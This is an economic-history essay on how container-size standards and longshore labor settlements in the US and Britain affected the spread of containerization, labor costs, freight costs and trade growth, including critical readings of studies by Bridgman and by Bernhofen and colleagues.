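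The usual economic account of this problem comes from *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986). The paper considers a market where a product is worth more to each user when others use compatible versions, and where many people already own the old kind. Because users can switch only gradually, the first to do so are temporarily incompatible with most other users and bear most of the burden of the transition.

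A simplified example with two shipping lines and invented numbers shows the effect. Each line has its own size of box and could switch to a standard one for $3 million. Once both have switched, they can swap and lease boxes, which is worth $1 million a year to each. A line that switches alone gets none of this benefit and spends an extra $1 million a year running two sizes side by side without help from other companies' yards and equipment. Over ten years, ignoring interest, the results are as follows.

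| What happens | First line | Second line | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither switches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both switch at once | +$7m | +$7m | +$14m |
| One switches, the other follows after four years | −$1m | +$3m | +$2m |
| One switches, the other never does | −$13m | 0 | −$13m |

With these numbers, a line gains by going first only if the other follows within three and a half years. If the second line needs four years, perhaps because it has just bought ships, the first line loses by going first, although the two together would gain. Each would rather be second, so neither moves. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia.

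They also describe the opposite danger, excess momentum, in which a market changes standards when it would have been better not to. This can happen because users who switch do not count the losses of those left with equipment built to the old standard.

A shipping line that owns no containers yet has an easier decision: whether to buy now or wait for the committee. If waiting a year would cost it $1 million in lost profit and buying the wrong size would cost $3 million to fix, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of choosing wrong is more than one in three. That chance falls as the committee narrows the options, so the line can sensibly order before the standard is published.

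A standards committee helps because it gives companies a reason to expect others to switch too. It can't force them, since ISO standards are voluntary, and it doesn't help with a company that would lose from switching even if everyone else did. Sea-Land was in that position on at least one route. *Containerization the unfinished battle for agreed standards* (Darker, 1968) reports that Sea-Land executives told a House subcommittee that moving the Puerto Rico service from 35-foot to 40-foot boxes would cut its profit margin from 10.7% to 4.2%. Sea-Land was lobbying at the time, so the figure deserves some caution, but a company that runs a whole route gains little from being able to swap boxes with others. Germane, a Stanford logistics professor with no obvious stake in the matter, thought a 35-foot box perfectly reasonable for a single overseas service if it fitted the ships. The expected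 loss of profit seems enough to explain Sea-Land's refusal there, without assuming inertia.

### Incumbents lost in committee and won in Congress

The biggest companies didn't get their way in the standards committee. National delegations voted at ISO, and road and railroad rules had set the container lengths. Levinson says shipping industry leaders treated McLean as an outsider and left him out of the talks.

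McLean argued that the market should set standards. The government was offering subsidies for container ships designed around the standard sizes, and Sea-Land and Matson pressed Congress for equal treatment. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 90-268* (1968) granted it on March 16, 1968, the month after ISO accepted its sizes. The law bars the government from preferring one carrier over another because of the length, height or width of its containers. It makes an exception for contracts where the Secretary of Defense finds that military needs require a particular size, even though the Navy had started the standardization effort. The ban is still in the U.S. Code's *Studies on cargo carriage and cargo containers* in 2026.

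American truckers also had complaints. H. M. Werksman, who ran a trucking company in Pittsburgh, told a trade conference that using a pair of standard 20-foot boxes meant losing 5,000 pounds of payload and 18% of the space. He wanted boxes 6 inches taller and thought it would be cheaper for Americans to pay for lowering the track in Europe's rail tunnels to fit them. A Maritime Administration official replied that the Europeans had built their railways for themselves and paid for them. ISO added the taller box in 1970, two years after publishing the first sizes.

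After that, change became much harder, and the incumbents were now the companies that had bought standard equipment. In the 1980s American delegates twice asked for bigger containers. The second request led to a 1991 committee draft for a box 49 feet long and 8 feet 6 inches wide. Most container ships could not have carried it without changes, and ports would have needed new cranes. A worldwide review found that the expected profits were marginal and the investment in existing boxes too large, and the committee dropped the idea. If the review was right, this was inertia but not excess inertia, because the change would have cost more than it was worth.

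### Did the standard start the rush?

Levinson writes that standardization "cleared the way" for container shipping to become an international business. Rua also links the standard to the upturn in her adoption curve. The timing roughly fits, but several facts count against the idea that the standard triggered the spread of container shipping.

Sea-Land opened its Atlantic service in April 1966, before ISO had published any container standards, and used its own boxes. The first containers to land in Germany, on May 6, were 35 feet long, according to the Container Handbook's *The history of the container*. By that September, other American owners had committed to large transatlantic services, Commercial Motor reported. In July 1967, 24-foot and 35-foot boxes still made up more than 55% of all containers in operation. That estimate comes from consultants who supported Sea-Land and Matson, but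 it is consistent with the two lines' 70% share of American traffic two years earlier. By the end of the decade, Sea-Land had 27,000 containers and served 30 ports, according to Invention & Technology's *Evolution of a Box*.

The order of events also counts against the claim. If shipping lines had only been waiting to learn the right length, they could have started ordering container ships in 1962, or in 1964 at the latest. But the subsidized American lines kept ordering breakbulk ships through 1965. Competition from Sea-Land apparently changed their minds. Egyedi reports that Sea-Land's rates, 12% below those of the shipping cartels, were an important reason European lines started using containers.

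The early container services slowed the standard down. Muller writes that companies had begun operating before ISO finished its work, which led to new requirements that affected acceptance of the corner fitting.

The standard still mattered. The lines that rushed to follow Sea-Land had to choose a container size, and by early 1968 many of the ships they were building were designed for 20-foot ISO boxes. If each line had picked its own length, as Sea-Land had, every port on a route might have needed several kinds of equipment. Darker doubted that British or European railways would carry nonstandard boxes at all. The draft sizes of 1964 probably helped lines converge years before the standard was published, because newcomers could see from them what the others would probably buy. Comparing countries can't show how much the standard mattered, because it reached all of them at the same time,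 along with the first Atlantic services and the Vietnam contracts.

The standard probably mattered more for how much cargo went into containers than for how soon countries built their first container port. A line can open a service with its own boxes, but exporters who use several lines, and companies that lease containers to all of them, need interchangeable boxes. Containers took a long time to become interchangeable. ISO left out the 35-foot box, so Sea-Land eventually had to convert a number of its ships, and in May 1978 a trade magazine was still reporting that Brazil aimed to ban 35-foot containers. By 1990, only 1.6% of the world's dry-cargo containers did not match the ISO lengths and heights.

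## What did dockworkers' unions agree to when containers arrived?

Shipping lines needed the consent of the dockworkers who would handle the containers. Longshoremen had spent decades winning rules about how cargo crossed a pier, and a crane that could lift 20 tons in a sealed box made most of those rules pointless. American longshoremen belonged to two unions, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union on the Pacific coast and the International Longshoremen's Association on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. Each eventually negotiated a settlement in which workers accepted new machinery or methods in return for pay, guarantees or a say over how employers used them.

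### The rules, and the power to defend them

Work rules are contract terms or customs that fix how a job is done. On the Pacific coast, many kinds of cargo were limited to 2,100 pounds per sling load, so moving 20 tons took about 19 lifts. Longshoremen had struck repeatedly in the 1930s to keep that limit. Under multiple-handling rules, if a truck delivered goods already stacked on a pallet, longshoremen had to put them down on the pier and restack them on another pallet before they could go aboard.

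The third rule fixed the size of the gang, the crew that works one hatch of a ship. A gang usually had eight men in the hold. Carlsson writes that most jobs needed only two to four, so the men worked "four-on, four-off", with half of them drinking coffee and playing cards while the other half loaded. Apart from the weight limit, which protected men's backs, the rules mostly protected jobs.

The Pacific union could defend these rules because it covered almost the whole coast. A federal board set common terms for the Pacific ports after a long strike in 1934, and from 1938 the union represented longshoremen at every Pacific port except three on Puget Sound. A shipping line that disliked the terms in San Francisco would meet the same ones in Los Angeles and Seattle, so it could not use bypass (moving work to a port or firm that an agreement does not bind). Employers could also make concessions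 more easily under a coastwide contract, because no rival down the coast could get the same labor more cheaply.

The Atlantic union wanted the same arrangement but never fully got it. It bargained port by port, with New York setting the pattern. In November 1956 some 60,000 longshoremen from Maine to Texas struck for a single contract, and a federal court then barred the union from bargaining for the whole industry. The 1957 contract set uniform wages, hours and benefit contributions from Maine to Virginia but left working conditions to each port. The presidents of the two unions met before the 1959 Pacific talks to try to arrange national bargaining, but they failed.

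### What Pacific employers bought in 1960

Since the early 1950s, employers had offered to share the gains from machinery if the union gave up its restrictions. In 1957 a union study concluded that the union could probably accept machines and still protect its members. In 1959 the employers put $1.5 million into a fund as a first payment while the two sides worked out the rest. In 1960 they stopped trying to calculate a share of the gains and offered a wage guarantee instead, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966).

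The union and the Pacific Maritime Association, which bargains for the employers, signed the full settlement on October 18, 1960. The Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change methods of work and use labor-saving devices. Employers no longer had to hire unnecessary men, and multiple handling ended. The 2,100-pound load limit stayed only where longshoremen built loads by hand in the old way. Wherever the method had changed, the employer set the load "within safe and practical limits".

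The new rule on gangs cut the crew mainly where machines did the work.

| Work in the hold | Men under the old custom | Minimum from 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Loading by hand | 8 | 8 |
| Unloading by hand | 8 | 6 |
| Loads landed or moved by machine | 8 | 4 |

A company that went on loading by hand still needed eight men, though they could no longer take turns sitting out. It could halve the crew only by mechanizing. The agreement therefore gave companies a reason to buy machines, which a simple cut in crew sizes would not have done.

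The agreement also let employers set crew sizes for new methods while a dispute was being settled. The employer had to discuss the crew size with the union first. If they disagreed, the employer could use its own number immediately and the union could go to arbitration, while everyone kept working. The union could still object to "speed-up", but the agreement defined this as an onerous load on the individual worker, not extra output from machines or better organization. If longshoremen stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could reduce their payments into the fund by up to $13,650 a day.

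The word "container" does not appear in the memorandum, although Matson had been carrying containers from California for two years. The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) later described containerization as part of the 1960 agreement, and in practice it was. The clauses on "unitized or packaged loads" fit containers well because they let such loads go straight to the ship's hoist without longshoremen rehandling them, and "new methods of operation" covered the crane.

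But those clauses dealt with cargo on the dock. Loose goods that needed a pallet before loading still had to go to longshoremen, but nothing reserved for them the packing of a container in a warehouse ten miles inland. The Pacific union could have asked New York longshoremen about the risk of losing this work, since they had refused in late 1958 to handle boxes that outsiders packed off the pier. Levinson (2012), in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*, is therefore too generous in saying that nobody could have foreseen this kind of loss in 1960.

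### What the longshoremen got

Employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, for a total of $29 million including the first $1.5 million. Carlsson puts the industry's savings over the same contract at about $200 million, so the workers' share was about a seventh. Economists call it rent sharing when workers use their bargaining power to capture part of the gain from a new technology.

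Only "fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, the top class on the union's lists, could draw on the fund. None of them could lose his job because of machinery. At least $11 million of the fund was set aside to guarantee wages for 35 hours a week. If the longshoremen of a port averaged fewer than 140 hours over four weeks, each eligible man received the shortfall in hours times $2.857, up to $400. At an average of 120 hours, the payment would be 20 × $2.857, or about $57, before deductions for outside earnings and unemployment insurance. The guarantee covered only work lost to machines and new methods, so the formula paid less when tonnage fell because trade was slack.

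The rest of the fund paid for retirement, death and disability benefits. A longshoreman with 25 years' service received $7,920 on top of his pension, either as a lump sum at 65 or as $220 a month for three years if he retired at 62. If the union and the employers agreed that the workforce was still too big, they could force men to retire early, with an extra $100 a month until they were 65. If the wage guarantee took only its $11 million minimum and there were no death or disability claims, the remaining $18 million could have paid the full retirement sum to about 2,270 men.

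The members ratified the agreement by two to one, according to Workers' Liberty, a British socialist group that considers the agreement a surrender. Younger men were the most critical, because they had given up the same working conditions as everyone else and for them the retirement money was decades away. Eric Hoffer, a writer who worked on the San Francisco docks, said his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" what earlier longshoremen had won. Men called the heavier sling loads "Bridges loads" after Harry Bridges, the union's president.

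### The 1966 renewal and the "steady men"

The fund paid out little for lost work because cargo grew fast enough to keep the men busy. Carlsson credits much of that growth to the Vietnam War, although the large American buildup began only in 1965. When the contract ended in 1966, the fund held $13 million, more than the full minimum reserved for the wage guarantee. The union voted to share out most of it, giving $1,200 to each of 10,000 full-time longshoremen.

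The renewed agreement then dropped the 35-hour guarantee in return for higher wages and a larger retirement sum, which Carlsson gives as $13,000 and Workers' Liberty as $13,600. Members understandably thought the guarantee was worth little, since the loss of work it protected them against had not happened. But most Pacific general cargo had moved into containers by the mid-1970s, so the union gave up the guarantee just before its members needed it.

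The 1966 contract also let employers keep "steady men", longshoremen who worked for one company. Until then, a union dispatch hall had sent longshoremen to whichever employer needed them that day, which spread the work around. Employers reasonably wanted the same trained people on their cranes every day, since each crane cost more than a million dollars. Longshoremen who opposed the clause thought it would split the union, because steady men would owe their jobs to a company and take the best of the remaining work. Members approved the contract by a ratio of only seven to five.

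### The strike of 1971–72

By 1969 container packing was moving to warehouses whose workers belonged to other unions, mostly the Teamsters, which represented truck drivers and warehouse workers. That August the Pacific union got a supplementary agreement on containers that held several shippers' goods. Longshoremen had to pack and unpack these containers at stations on or next to the dock, or they could not go on the ship. Containers filled at a factory, the vast majority, were exempt.

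When the main contract ran out on July 1, 1971, about 15,000 longshoremen closed the Pacific ports in the first coastwide strike since 1948. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975* records the strike. The union wanted a guaranteed week's work or pay, higher wages, and control of container packing. On October 1 the Atlantic union also struck, and for a few days dockworkers were out on every American coast. President Nixon obtained an injunction under the Taft-Hartley Act, which allows an 80-day halt to strikes that threaten national health or safety. Pacific longshoremen went back in October, struck again on January 17, 1972, and began returning on February 21, after a total of 134 days on strike.

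The dispute over steady men continued during the injunction and kept the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach partly shut until November, when a judge ordered both sides back to work. In July 1972, after the strike ended, an arbitrator let employers keep using steady men but limited each man to 22 days a month.

On wages and security the union did better. The top class of longshoremen got a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week, and the class below got 18. Employers also agreed to pay $1 for every long ton (2,240 pounds) in containers that outsiders had packed within 50 miles of a port, to help fund the guarantee. But the employers capped the cost of the guarantee at $5.2 million a year. For 15,000 men at the basic rate of $4.70 an hour, that is about 74 hours' pay each, or two weeks' worth. That was enough to get men through a bad month, but not to replace their wages if most of the work had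 disappeared.

The government then undid parts of the settlement. The Pay Board, which ran wage controls, cut the first raise from 72 cents an hour to 42. Freight forwarders, firms that collect and pack small shipments, complained that the container tax was an illegal attempt to drive them out. On May 16, 1972, a federal judge struck down the tax and the rule giving longshoremen the packing work near ports. The two sides returned to the 1969 wording, and in June a judge ruled against that too.

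Carlsson writes that the final agreement differed little from the employers' first offer. That seems accurate for the steady men, but less so for the guarantee. According to the Bureau, the union rejected the employers' April 1971 offer mainly because it lacked job security. The 1973 contract raised the cap on the guarantee to $6 million and allowed the registered workforce to shrink only through normal departures. The 30 cents was restored in 1974, when wage controls ended.

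### The Atlantic and Gulf coasts: royalties and a guaranteed income

In late 1958, New York members of the Atlantic union stopped handling containers packed away from the pier by workers outside the union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972). They then extended the ban to companies that had not used such containers before October 1956. The employers promised that no jobs would be lost to containers during the contract, and the union agreed to handle them for every company already using them on November 12, 1958. The agreement protected early users and held up newcomers, who had to notify the union if they planned to start using containers.

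The 1959 contract kept the standard gang of 20 men, and the two sides sent the question of payment to arbitration. In November 1960, a month after the Pacific agreement, the arbitrators awarded New York longshoremen a royalty of 35 cents to $1 for each gross ton of container cargo, depending on how much of the ship was fitted for containers. Employers paid it into a fund for the workers. They would owe at most $15 for a box holding 15 tons, which was little compared with the cost of port handling. Boston and Baltimore accepted the idea without settling the details, and Philadelphia and Hampton Roads, in Virginia, had no fund.

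Gang size was harder to settle than the use of containers. In 1962 employers wanted to replace the 20-man gang with flexible gangs of 8 to 16, and the dispute led to a 39-day strike. The union gave way in the next contract, which cut the gang to 18 men in April 1966 and 17 in October 1967. The Pacific figures count only the men in the hold, so the gang sizes aren't directly comparable, but this change was much slower than the one Pacific employers had bought in 1960.

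In return, the Atlantic union got a guaranteed annual income. New York members rejected the deal in early January 1965, went on strike, and accepted it in a second vote at the end of the month. Accounts differ on how many hours were guaranteed because the number varied by port and year.

| Port | April 1966 | October 1967 | End of 1969 | October 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,080 | 2,080 |
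| Philadelphia | 1,300 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Baltimore | none | none | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Hampton Roads | none | none | 1,600 | 1,700 |

Boston longshoremen were also guaranteed 2,080 hours a year from October 1969, the equivalent of 40 hours a week. For the first six months of the plan, New York and Philadelphia longshoremen were guaranteed half the annual hours.

A dockworker qualified if he had been paid for at least 700 hours in the previous year. If he again found only 700 hours of work under the 1,600-hour guarantee, employers owed him 900 hours' pay, about $3,100 at the 1966 rate. He lost eight hours of the guarantee for each day he refused work or did not turn up, and holiday pay, vacation pay and unemployment benefits were deducted from the total. By October 1970 the full New York guarantee was worth almost $9,600 a year.

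This promise was far stronger than the Pacific one. It covered men individually and, unlike the 1960 Pacific agreement, had no exclusion for slack trade. Levinson reports that a tax on containers was still funding payments to New York longshoremen under the plan in 2005. He describes the Atlantic union as resisting automation and the Pacific union as sympathizing with employers, which is accurate for about 1960. But by 1972 the two had reached similar bargains, and the Pacific union had sent a committee to study Atlantic container work before making its demands.

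Levinson also credits the Pacific agreement with making Los Angeles and Long Beach the country's largest container ports. But the agreement covered San Francisco too, so it can't have been the only cause.

### Who packs the box?

Royalties and guarantees compensated longshoremen for lost work, while the packing rules were meant to keep some of that work for them. In the 1968 negotiations, the Atlantic union demanded the right to pack and unpack all containers except those a manufacturer had filled. New York employers offered it this work on containers that held several firms' goods and were consolidated within 50 miles of the port.

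Because the Atlantic union bargained port by port, it had to protect its members from one another as well as from the shipping lines. Locals in the other ports objected to the first version because they feared that freight forwarders elsewhere would send their containers through New York and take work from the smaller ports. The final wording protected those ports, and New York's longshoremen went back to work in February 1969 after a strike of about two months, the longest in that port's history. Philadelphia's employers had said they could not afford New York's benefits without higher productivity, and the port's first full container ships arrived only that April.

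The truckers and warehouse companies that lost business challenged the packing rules before the National Labor Relations Board, which decides such disputes. American law lets a union fight to preserve its members' own work, but forbids it to pressure their employer to stop doing business with another firm. The rules were therefore legal if packing containers was the dockworkers' traditional loading work moved to a new place, but an illegal boycott if it was a new job that warehouses had created.

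The Board took the second view. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 1980 because the Board had looked only at what warehouse workers did and ignored how the container had changed longshoremen's work. In 1985 the Court upheld the rules. But in 1987 the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean carriers, found that the rules broke the shipping laws, and an appeals court agreed the next year. The Pacific version had lasted only a few months before judges struck it down in 1972. So longshoremen got much less lasting benefit from control of packing than from cash.

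### Tilbury and Felixstowe

British dockworkers had protection that American longshoremen lacked. Under the National Dock Labour Scheme, which began in 1947, only registered dockworkers could load and unload ships at the ports it covered. Unions held half the seats on the local boards that controlled who joined and left the register. The scheme left out some small ports, including Felixstowe on the east coast, which had very little traffic at the time.

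London's new container berths were at Tilbury, down the Thames from the old docks. From early 1968, the Transport and General Workers' Union would not let its members work most container services there until employers had settled pay and conditions for the London docks more widely. The ban lasted until 1970 and left expensive cranes and berths largely unused, while container lines went to Felixstowe and ports in continental Europe.

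Felixstowe, which had opened a container terminal in 1967, employed its dockworkers directly and did not have to use the register. Many of them belonged to the same union as the men at Tilbury, but the Tilbury ban did not apply to them. Felixstowe kept growing after the ban ended and became Britain's largest container port. Tilbury's dockworkers had about as much control over their port as any dockworkers in the world, but weaker control over every port would have helped them more. Felixstowe also had deep water nearby and room to build, so it would probably have taken a good share of the traffic anyway.

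British dockers also fought over who packed containers. In 1972 they picketed inland depots where other workers did the packing, and in July a court jailed five of them for refusing to stop. Strikes spread, and the five were released within days. A national dock strike followed, and the settlement offered more money to dockers who would leave the industry.

### How many jobs went

A container ship needed about 850 hours of work, 92% less than the 11,088 hours needed for the ship it replaced, according to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, which draws on a book about Pacific longshoremen. Dock employment fell much more slowly during the first years of the settlements.

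| Dockworkers | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Pacific coast, under the contract | 18,000 in 1958 | 13,000 in 1973 | −28% |
| US Atlantic and Gulf coasts, on strike | 60,000 in 1956 | 46,000 in 1968 | −23% |
| Britain, on the register | roughly 60,000 in 1967 | 9,400 in 1989 | −84% |

The rows measure slightly different things. The Atlantic figures are the numbers of men reported on strike, which rose from 50,000 in 1962 to 60,000 in 1964, though the workforce did not grow that much. The British row ends in the year the government abolished the scheme, much later than the other rows end, and leaves out the jobs created at Felixstowe.

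The Pacific coast series is the most consistent. It shows the number of dockworkers falling to 17,000 in 1962 and 15,000 in 1971, then by another 2,000 in two years. Until the late 1960s, most cargo still moved without containers and the amount of cargo grew each year, so retirements could absorb the job losses. Keeping the no-layoff promise of 1960 therefore cost employers little. When they made a similar promise in 1973, far more of the cargo was in containers, and they capped the cost of the weekly guarantee.

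## Did the labor settlements delay the container, or only the savings from it?

Unions could affect the container in several ways, not all of which would delay it. If dockworkers refuse to work a machine, it sits idle for as long as the refusal lasts. If they work it in return for part of the savings, there is no delay, but customers gain less. Employers may also never buy the machine if they expect a union to claim most of the return once the money is spent. Economists call this hold-up, and it is hard to measure because there is no record of the machines that companies decided not to buy.

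Most of the evidence from the American docks suggests that employers paid workers to accept containers. The switch to containers went ahead, but port labor costs fell much more slowly than the amount of work. Workers' refusal to handle containers did serious damage at a few ports, and hold-up probably mattered less than the theory predicts.

### Bargaining before or after the crane arrives

Suppose a machine costs 100 and saves 180 over its life. If the company buys it and the workers then bargain for half the saving, the company gets back only 90. The company expects this, so it does not buy the machine. If the two sides bargain before the purchase, they can split the net gain of 80 equally. Each gets 40, so the company buys the machine.

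The result also depends on how much of the 100 the company could recover by selling the machine. A company that can sell up and leave has less to fear from a strike. Presidente (2022), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, builds this into a wage formula, which in simpler notation is

workers' share = β × [S − (1 − σ) × C]

S is the saving, C is the cost of the machine, β is the fraction that workers can win, and σ is the part of the cost that is sunk, which the company can't get back. When β is one half, the example gives these results.

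| Part of the cost that is sunk | Workers get | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Half | 65 | 15 |
| Four fifths | 80 | 0 |
| All | 90 | −10 |

So late bargaining prevents this investment only if more than four fifths of the cost is sunk. For much of what shipping lines bought, the sunk share was smaller. A line could sell a container ship or move it to another route, and it could use its containers anywhere. But it couldn't move a terminal, and although lines at ports such as Oakland rented theirs, long leases tied them to the port.

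The agreements came early enough to help. Both coasts had terms for the new methods by the end of 1960, before any American line had opened a container service to Europe. The contracts could not settle everything in advance, because a crane outlasts a five-year agreement and the union can ask for more at each renewal, as the Pacific union did in 1971. But by then American companies and ports had begun spending heavily on ships, containers and terminals. They might have spent even more without the unions, but their spending suggests they were not badly afraid of losing their investment.

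The subsidized American lines kept ordering breakbulk ships for five years after the 1960 settlements, which also suggests that employers were not waiting for the unions' consent.

Refusing to handle containers had a clearer effect than the settlements did. London lost traffic because of the two-year ban at Tilbury and never fully won it back, but containers still spread in Britain. Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015) calculate in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* that containers carried about 20% of Britain's containerizable trade in 1967 and about 80% in 1973.

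### How much of the labor saving reached employers

The best evidence on payment comes from Bridgman, who collected records of hours, tonnage, wages and benefits for the Port of New York and New Jersey and for the Pacific coast. His test uses labor cost per ton, which is the cost of an hour's work divided by the tons moved in that hour. At New York, tons per hour rose 38% from 1966 to 1970. If the cost of an hour's work had stayed the same after inflation, labor cost per ton would have fallen to 1/1.38 of its old level, a drop of about 27%. Bridgman argues that in a competitive market, employers would have saved that much and passed it on.

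The table compares this prediction with what happened, after adjusting for the general price of goods.

| Change in labor cost per ton | 1966–70 | 1966–75 | 1960–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New York/New Jersey** | | | |
| Predicted from output per hour | −27.4% | −57.7% | −85.2% |
| Wages only | −21.8% | −44.8% | −64.4% |
| Wages and benefits | −11.4% | −13.8% | −31.2% |
| **Pacific coast** | | | |
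| Predicted from output per hour | −35.7% | −64.8% | −91.1% |
| Wages only | −47.8% | −47.8% | −76.7% |
| Wages and benefits | −37.0% | −37.0% | −64.4% |

Wage costs per ton in New York fell almost as much as predicted through 1970, but rising benefits used up most of the saving. By 1975 output per hour had grown 136%, which alone should have cut every $100 that employers spent on labor per ton in 1966 to $42. They paid $86, so about three quarters of the possible saving had gone to the workers, including men who drew a guaranteed income while they had little to do.

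After inflation, an hour of work at New York cost employers about twice as much in 1975 as in 1966. Wages rose only about 30%, and benefits and guarantees account for the rest. The prediction assumes that hourly pay would just have kept up with prices. American workers were getting real raises in the late 1960s, so part of the gap would have opened even at ports without a union, but ordinary raises can't explain a doubling.

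The workers' share depends on the price index. When Bridgman uses the value of a ton of each port's exports instead of general prices, New York's labor cost falls 33.1% by 1975, and the workers' share of the possible saving drops from three quarters to about two fifths. The general index is probably the better choice, because export values jumped after the 1973 oil shock, and tariff cuts shifted trade toward expensive manufactures.

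The Pacific results are harder to interpret. Labor cost there fell slightly more than predicted up to 1970, but the decline then fell well behind the prediction. This fits the order of events, since the 1960 payment was a modest fixed sum and the weekly pay guarantee came in 1972. But the Pacific figures for 1966–70 and 1966–75 are identical to the decimal for wages and total cost, which looks like a copying error. Measured against export values, labor cost fell 61.0% through 1975, close to the predicted 64.8%. Bridgman also writes that Pacific labor costs rose at first and were about as high in 1969 as in the early 1950s. That is compatible with a 37% fall from 1966 to 1970 only if 1966 was an unusually expensive year or costs dropped sharply in 1970. The New York evidence is therefore the firmer part of his case. New York was also the bigger port, with 33% of American waterborne exports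 by value in 1965, against 13% for the whole Pacific coast.

Bridgman says the settlements delayed the container's effect on labor cost by about a decade, but his own figures suggest that the workers' gain lasted longer. Between 1960 and 1988, output per hour at New York rose almost sevenfold, while labor cost per ton fell by less than a third. New workers could not join the guaranteed income plan, so its cost shrank as the older men retired.

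An appendix to his paper gives a model of a union that can block a new technology and uses that power to raise wages until employers want exactly as many hours of work as before. Labor cost per unit then changes by the factor

(A / A′)^(1 / [1 + (ρ − 1)(1 − α)])

A and A′ are productivity before and after, ρ measures how strongly customers respond to price, and 1 − α is labor's share of costs. If productivity doubles in a competitive market, cost halves. With ρ at 3 and labor at half of costs, the exponent is one half and cost falls by only 29%. The union gains most when cheaper handling attracts a lot of extra cargo (in Bridgman's text this is inelastic demand, but the formula implies that it is elastic). Dock employment on the Atlantic coast fell, so the model is better as an illustration than as a description of what happened.

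### When a payment also slows the machine

A labor settlement discourages employers from adopting a new method if they can pay less by keeping the old one. The Pacific fund of 1960 largely avoided this, because employers as a group owed $5 million a year however many containers they moved. New York's royalty applied only to container cargo, so it was a small tax on the new method.

The guaranteed annual income delayed some of the industry's wage savings from the crane. When a crane took hours of work from a New York longshoreman who was already below his guaranteed total, employers had to pay him for those hours anyway, so the industry as a whole saved no wages on him until he retired. An individual company still gained by hiring longshoremen for fewer hours, because the whole industry shared the cost of the guarantee. Containers also saved money by shortening ships' time in port, and the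 guarantee did not affect those savings. If containers had saved only wages, the guarantee might have slowed their adoption considerably.

### Freight costs

Even large savings on the dock would help importers only if shipping lines passed them on. Official American figures for freight costs on all imports begin in 1974, when containers were already common, but Bridgman found an overlooked series from the Census Bureau and the Tariff Commission that starts in 1965. It compares the value of imports at the foreign port with their value on arrival, so goods worth $100 abroad and $107 when landed have a freight cost of 7%.

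That figure fell from 10% in 1965 to 6.7% in 1973, but most of the drop came in 1965–66, before containers carried much foreign trade. From 1967 it barely moved. Bridgman also sorted imports by how often each kind of good traveled in containers, using 1980 records from the port of Montreal. Between 1966 and 1970, freight costs fell most for wood and for petroleum, which moves in tankers. They hardly changed, or even rose, for clothing and other consumer goods, which mostly traveled in containers.

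The larger fall came after 1973, as this comparison shows.

| | 1967–73 | 1973–88 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in tariffs, percentage points | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Fall in freight cost, percentage points | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Growth of US exports relative to goods output | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Economists had puzzled over the first and last rows because trade grew just as fast after 1973, although tariffs fell much less. Once freight is included, trade costs fell by about the same amount in both periods (5.8 and 5.7 points), and a standard trade model can account for the growth in both with the same response to cost.

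These data can't show that the unions delayed cheaper freight, because they cover port labor and leave out other costs that changed in those years. Ports were buying cranes and land, shipping lines were replacing their fleets, and oil shocks made sailing more expensive in the 1970s. Bridgman himself thinks containers may have raised shipping costs at first. The freight figure is also a ratio, so it falls when goods become more expensive, as oil did after 1973. The Shipping Act of 1984 also deregulated the industry during the later period. *Off the Waterfront* (El-Sahli and Upward, 2017) summarizes research showing that American dockworkers' earnings rose after the act, which fits poorly with the idea that freight got cheaper because dockworkers lost their premium.

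The data also include no port without a union, so Bridgman has to compare New York and the Pacific coast with a theoretical market. The gap between output per hour and labor cost at New York is a solid result, but we can still only guess how much sooner freight would have become cheaper without the settlements.

### Did trade grow before freight got cheaper?

Bernhofen and colleagues find that containers increased trade substantially, which would be surprising if containers had done little to lower freight costs before the late 1970s. They follow trade in individual products among 157 countries from 1962 to 1990 and record when both countries in a pair had begun handling containers by port or rail. They then compare trade growth in these pairs with growth in pairs where at least one country had not yet begun.

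For 22 industrialized countries, trade was 1,240% higher 15 years after both partners had adopted containers. For all countries the figure was 900%. A 1,240% rise is more than thirteenfold, while world trade as a whole grew about sevenfold between the early 1960s and 1990. Both figures can be right because the estimate gives a tiny trade in one product as much weight as a huge one. The estimate has also changed a lot. In a 2013 draft of the paper, Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller put the gain among rich countries at about 700% over 20 years and said it could be interpreted as causal.

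The published version adds a second comparison, because countries did not adopt containers at random and, in the worldwide sample, trade was already growing faster between future adopters before they adopted. It compares goods that German engineers had classed in 1968 as suitable for containers with other goods. Among the rich countries, trade in suitable goods grew 17.4% more than trade in the others in the five years around adoption. Worldwide, the difference was about 14% and took longer to appear. Removing from the comparison group the goods that had moved into containers by 2003 raises the rich-country figure to 85% over ten years.

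The second comparison gives much smaller effects, partly because it compares goods suited to containers with other goods. A new railway terminal or a faster port can help both kinds, and the comparison subtracts that shared benefit.

Bridgman offers another reason why trade in containerizable goods grew. Between 1967 and 1972, just as container ships were arriving, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) carried out a set of tariff cuts called the Kennedy Round. The cuts fell most heavily on manufactured goods, which are also the goods that fit in containers.

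This explanation is a problem for the more cautious of the two estimates. Bernhofen and colleagues trust the comparison between goods because they find it hard to think of anything else that would have affected only the goods that fit in containers. The Kennedy Round tariff cuts are a good candidate. Bernhofen and colleagues control for GATT membership, but only as a yes-or-no variable, which doesn't change when two existing members cut tariffs on each other's goods. They also allow each product its own worldwide growth rate, which removes part of the problem, but not the part specific to trade between rich members. Their check for differences in growth before adoption would also miss the tariff cuts, which came at the same time as the containers.

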